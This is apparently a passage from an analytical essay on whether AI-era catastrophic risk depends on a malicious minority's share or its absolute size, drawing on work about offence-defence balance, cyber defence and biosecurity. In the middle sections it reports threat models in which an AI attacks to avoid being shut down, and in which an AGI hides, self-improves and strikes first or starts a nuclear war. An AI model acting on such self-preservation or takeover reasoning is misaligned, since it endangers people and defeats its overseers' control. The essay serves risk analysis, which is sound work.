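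A wider growth gap reduces risk much more under the share model than under the absolute model. If the malicious side grew at 16% instead of 18%, the total risk under the share model would halve to 2.5%. Under the absolute model, the chance of a catastrophe would still pass one half, about two and a half years later than at 18%. If the gap widened because the safe side grew at 22%, the absolute model's result wouldn't change. The share model is also less reassuring if new malicious actors keep appearing, because a malicious share that settles at 1% leaves a risk of 0.1% every year.

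### When a handful of people is enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case that danger could be absolute. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls are white, meaning beneficial, and some are grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it.

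Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If anyone could have made one from household materials, he thinks governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

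Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

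How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm each use does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five moderately skilled people could build a single bulky nuclear device in a year. If the same team could make a biological agent that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The malicious share of resources hardly matters in such cases, as some invented figures show. If one person in ten million wants to cause mass destruction, there are about 800 such people, and with average wealth they hold 0.00001% of the world's resources. Suppose one in a hundred of them succeeds each year. If each success destroys a city, the world loses about eight cities a year. If one success is enough to destroy civilisation, civilisation has about a 0.03% chance of surviving a single year.

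Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a blog reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of the common claim that guns, germs, computer hacking and similar means are letting ever smaller groups do more damage, because he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. He also warned that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases can lead to bad policy. The lack of data is a fair objection to claims about the present, but we could learn little from a trend in past attacks about a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

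### What the majority can't copy

If each side could copy the other's methods, a majority would keep its share of influence. Christiano's 2019 essay on this assumption lists human fragility, threats and recklessness among the ways it could fail. In each case the minority has an option that is useless to the majority, so the majority's size doesn't offset it.

Unlike people, a population of AI systems with its own power supply doesn't need food, breathable air or protection from disease, so it could use a weapon against people that they couldn't usefully turn against it. Malicious humans have less of this advantage because their own weapon might kill them, although that won't deter someone who is willing to die.

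Threats favour whoever cares less about the damage. Suppose a group with 1% of the world's resources threatens mass destruction unless it gets another 5%. The majority can't make an equivalent threat, because the group values little that the majority could destroy. If the majority gives in, the malicious share rises to 6% and others learn that threats work. If it has a firm policy of never giving in, fewer groups will try, but a group that doesn't believe the policy might carry out its threat.

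Reckless gambles can also be good bets for a small group. Suppose a group with a 1% share has a plan that has a 5% chance of giving it control of everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. On average, the plan raises its share to 5%. A majority that already holds 99% can't gain much by gambling, since even a certain victory would add only one percentage point.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) points out that an AI with harmful aims has a reason to attack despite a low chance of success if it expects its developer to shut it down once it is obsolete, because waiting means certain defeat. It might also attack because it overestimates its chances. Such attacks would often fail and warn everyone else, so an AI that attacks early is less worrying than a patient one, unless a single early success is enough to do decisive harm.

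### The opponent who hides and strikes first

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) is about a patient opponent. Herd assumes that developers learn to build AGI that reliably obeys orders, and that more and more people get access to such an AGI. In this scenario, somebody eventually orders an AGI to hide, build up its own industry, make itself more intelligent and attack when it is likely to win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if they all held back, but whoever attacks first probably wins.

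Such a group could become large before anyone had much time to respond. Suppose it starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and doubles them every month, while everybody else's resources double every year. Its share passes 1% in less than four months, and it matches the rest of the world after 11. The majority can easily defeat it if inspectors find it in the third month, but after ten months it already has more than half as much as everybody else combined.

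Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* According to Herd's summary, Byrnes focuses on an AGI with its own harmful aims that attacks before people have strengthened their computer networks and institutions, mainly by starting a nuclear war between countries. Such an attacker would need few resources because the majority already has the weapons. Herd thinks a human is more likely to order the attack, because he expects developers mostly to succeed in making AGI obey.

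Eli Tyre, whose analysis Herd also cites, wrote that such conflicts would be hard to prevent if the decisive weapon favoured either the attacker or the side with the more intelligent AI, and if someone could develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Tyre considered these assumptions reasonable because an attacker can choose from all possible weapons and needs only one that meets both conditions.

One of Herd's readers saw a contradiction in the argument. If the first side to attack can win and stop anyone else from building a rival AI, then well-meaning people who get AGI first can do the same to protect the world. If that is too difficult for them, an attacker couldn't hold on to its victory either. Herd replied that the act might be possible but bloody, so decent people would hesitate and the worst actor would go first. The protectors would probably also have to take enormous power, and if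 they did so illegitimately, they would become part of the malicious minority.

The advantage of striking first can also turn ordinary governments into attackers. Bostrom treats this as a separate kind of vulnerability because it doesn't require anyone with unusual motives. During the Cold War, nuclear submarines reduced the danger because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack and so avoid retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a reason to attack for fear that the other would attack first. A majority can reduce this danger by making sure enough of its computers, hospitals and armed forces would survive a first strike, although the prospect of retaliation still won't deter people who don't mind dying.

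### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

The case for relative danger starts with the majority's ability to stop the minority, which the strategy-stealing argument leaves out. Besides imitating the minority, the majority can refuse to sell it chips, infiltrate it, arrest its members and shut down its machines.

If stopping a malicious group takes a fixed multiple of that group's resources, the danger depends on the group's share of total resources. If the multiple is ten and the malicious share is 1%, the safe majority needs about a tenth of its resources to contain the minority. Once the share falls to 0.5%, the majority needs only about a twentieth and can keep the rest in reserve against surprises.

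This works only against groups that somebody has found, and defenders face restrictions that attackers ignore. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that an AI that obeys its owners must also obey the laws that bind them, so it might not be allowed to stop a dangerous AI. For example, a company's defensive AI may trace an attack to a computer in another country but have no right to shut that computer down. Giving it that right would speed up defence, but AI systems could then break into innocent people's computers by mistake.

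### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy attacking is compared with defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when attackers and defenders both spend more. It finds that the increased spending tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Defences become much more effective once they leave no gaps. A wall along half of a border, for example, does little good because an invader can walk around it. Extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes it far more than twice as effective. A richer attacker can exploit gaps better, but only until the defender has closed them all.

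Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a system has N hidden flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw at random until there are none left. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is:

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them. If each side finds 10, the attacker gets 9 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker gets 25, and if the defender finds all 100, the attacker gets none.

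In the running example, let each unit of resources find one flaw in a system that has 1,000:

| Years | Found by the malicious side | Found by the safe side | Usable in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 490 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 731 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8.7 | 1,000 | 0 |

The danger more than doubles in eight years even though the malicious share is falling, and it disappears four years later. But this result depends on the number of flaws staying the same. If people write new software as fast as the economy grows, so that the number of flaws also grows at 20% a year, the safe side always finds just under a tenth of them. The number of usable flaws then grows at 18% a year, the same rate as in the model where risk follows absolute size. So which risk model applies depends partly on whether the safe side's growth creates new things to attack as quickly as it pays for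 defence.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together are enough for defence to win eventually. The defender must be able to cover every point of attack, an attack on a fully covered point must fail, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point. They think missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions and defence against drone swarms might. They left attacks with pathogens to later research.

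They also considered what happens when AI gets better at finding flaws. In their model, this has the same effect as more investment on both sides, so it could help attackers first and defenders later. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, because a flaw that the defender has also found is no use to the attacker.

### Does the balance ever change much?

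If new technology seldom gives attackers a lasting advantage, the danger from a minority is more likely to be in proportion to its share. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok argued from history that such advantages are rare. The death rate from war varies enormously from year to year but shows no clear long-run trend over centuries in which weapons changed radically. He suggested that attackers also have to defend themselves, so anyone who invents a powerful new weapon has a strong reason to look for a defence against it.

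O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, found the evidence less comforting. War deaths don't measure the offence-defence balance directly, since strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage can also be enough to do decisive harm. Stronger states have often conquered or destroyed weaker societies, and a return to balance a century later didn't help the victims. An AI also might not have to protect itself from its own weapons if they harm only living things.

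O'Keefe also pointed out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier, even though the typical war hasn't. A reader suggested this is because wars now involve more of the world at once. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the country's people, but it hardly affected the global death rate. This explanation weakens the evidence that weapons drove the trend, but the concern remains because a conflict that reaches everyone could be decisive.

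*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* explains that the balance might recover after a new weapon appears, because defenders spend more when they have more to lose. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner will pay for any effective protection that costs less than the carrier.

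This is persuasive when an effective defence exists and its buyer has time to install it. A reply to the essay points out that rivals can keep adjusting to each other only while the balance between them changes slowly compared with how fast they adapt. After a large and rapid change, one side may win before the other has responded. Rifles killed a few leaders while their guards learned to prevent such attacks, but a weapon that could kill most people wouldn't allow that kind of learning.

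### What the evidence from computer security shows

Researchers have argued for decades about whether cyberspace favours attackers. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reports that scholars appear to lean towards the view that it does. He expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending, but also to help people design products with fewer flaws.

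Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, gives several reasons why AI could come to help attackers more, although it has mostly helped defenders so far. One is that the best AI now needs a lot of computing each time someone uses it. A defender may be unable to afford that for every system it owns, while an attacker can concentrate on one. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, and the world relies on 100,000 programs. Defenders would need $1 billion to search them all. If the attacker can afford only one search, a majority with 99 times its budget could search only 99 programs, so the majority would have to be far richer than that or guess where the attacker will look.

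Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI. An attacker whose AI crashes the wrong machine can try again, but a hospital can't risk its security software crashing the wrong machine. Withers's remaining reason is that AI might carry out entire attacks by itself. Sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled work, which is partly why cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

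When Withers wrote this in September 2025, there were only early signs that AI could run complex attacks alone. By July 2026, Kimi K3 had carried out one complete attack on an undefended simulated network. This removes part of the limit on skilled labour that Withers described, but it doesn't show how well such attacks would work against an alert security team. Withers also argues that research, regulation and decisions about who gets new models can still shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

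Many of the likely victims don't have an alert security team. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", meaning companies with old software and few security staff. In British government figures they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. These figures are only a rough guide to exposure, because some companies may update promptly without a formal policy and others may not follow the policy they have.

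Murphy and Stone argue that such companies have mostly been safe because there are more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers. Research they cite found that human experts took about three weeks on average to turn a software flaw into a working attack. AI makes each attack cheaper, so attackers can go after companies that weren't worth the trouble before. The open model that cheaply turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks fits this prediction. Such low costs also mean that a malicious group could attack many targets without needing to profit from them.

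Large technology companies already use AI to defend themselves. Google used it to find a flaw in the widely used SQLite database software that human reviewers had missed, and the flaw was fixed before it reached an official release. Total spending on cyber defence was on course to reach $213 billion in 2025. But Google's spending does little for a water company that runs its own old software. The safe majority can be much richer than the minority and still leave many gaps, because its members decide separately how much to spend.

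### Why biological risk is different

Biological weapons come closer to the model in which risk depends on absolute size. A single successful attack with a contagious pathogen can do enormous harm, and much of the protection has to reach individual people or buildings. Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological weapons and would probably have used them, so some people do have the motive.

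Attackers also face physical obstacles. Murphy and Stone point out that making a biological weapon requires a laboratory, while a cyberattack needs only a laptop. This gives the majority places to intervene that it doesn't have in computer security. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people wouldn't buy their own machines. The better these controls work, the more the danger depends on what the majority does, as in the share model. The controls could fail if cheap equipment or better AI made the controlled services unnecessary.

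The cyber evidence doesn't settle how the balance between attack and defense in biology will change. A software company can send the same repair to a billion computers in a day. There is no equivalent for human bodies, and a mistake in a vaccine is much harder to reverse than a mistake in a software update.

### Turning a lead into a defence

If the danger depends on the malicious side's absolute size, a lead in AI reduces the risk only if the safe side uses it to improve defences. Even a very good defence becomes inadequate if the malicious side keeps growing. In the absolute model, the chance of a catastrophe passes one half in year 27, and a one-off improvement that cuts the yearly risk tenfold delays this only to year 40. To hold the yearly risk at 0.1%, defences would have to improve by 18% every year.

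Suppose the safe side could achieve that by spending a tenth of its returns on defence. Its growth rate would fall to 18%, the same as the malicious side's, so the malicious share would stay at 1% instead of shrinking. But the chance of a catastrophe over the first 27 years would fall from about one half to under 3%. A government that judged its safety by the malicious share would reject the defence spending because it would not see this benefit.

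The safe side also needs to finish each defence in time. Start counting on the day it first has a dangerous capability. The malicious side gets the same capability after the time lead has passed, and then needs some time to prepare an attack. A defence arrives in time if:

development time + deployment time < time lead + attacker's preparation time

If the left side is larger, the difference is the period during which people are exposed.

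Suppose software defenders get a new AI four months before attackers do, a lead within the range of measured lags for open models. They use it to find a flaw on day 0 and have a repair ready on day 14. If the attackers have to find the flaw themselves, they can't do so until about day 120. Even a company that takes three months to install the repair is safe by day 104.

But a published repair can reveal the flaw. Suppose attackers can study it and have a working attack three days later, on day 17. Most of the four-month lead is then worthless for this flaw, and the outcome depends on how quickly each user installs the repair:

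| Who installs the repair | Protected on | Attack possible from | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with automatic updates (1 day) | Day 15 | Day 17 | None |
| A company that takes two weeks | Day 28 | Day 17 | 11 days |
| A company that takes six months | Day 194 | Day 17 | 177 days |

Under these assumptions, even a company that meets the two-week standard is exposed for 11 days. Installing updates automatically would shorten that period, and so would sending repairs to hospitals and power companies before publishing them, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Making AI find flaws faster wouldn't shorten it.

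A physical defence is far slower. Suppose a country decides to clean the air in its public buildings to slow the spread of airborne disease. Designing and funding the programme takes a year, and installing the equipment takes another four. The malicious side again gets the dangerous capability after four months and needs another eight to prepare, so it can attack after one year. The defence isn't complete until year five, so people are exposed for four years.

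If the risk of an attack is 1% a year during the four years of exposure, and the equipment protects nobody until the last building is finished, the chance of a catastrophe rises by about 4 percentage points. If protection increases evenly as workers finish each building, it rises by about 2 points. Extending the lead from four months to eight would shorten the exposure by only four months. To finish in time, the country would have to start four years before the most advanced AI has the dangerous capability, when nobody can yet demonstrate the threat and the money may be wasted.
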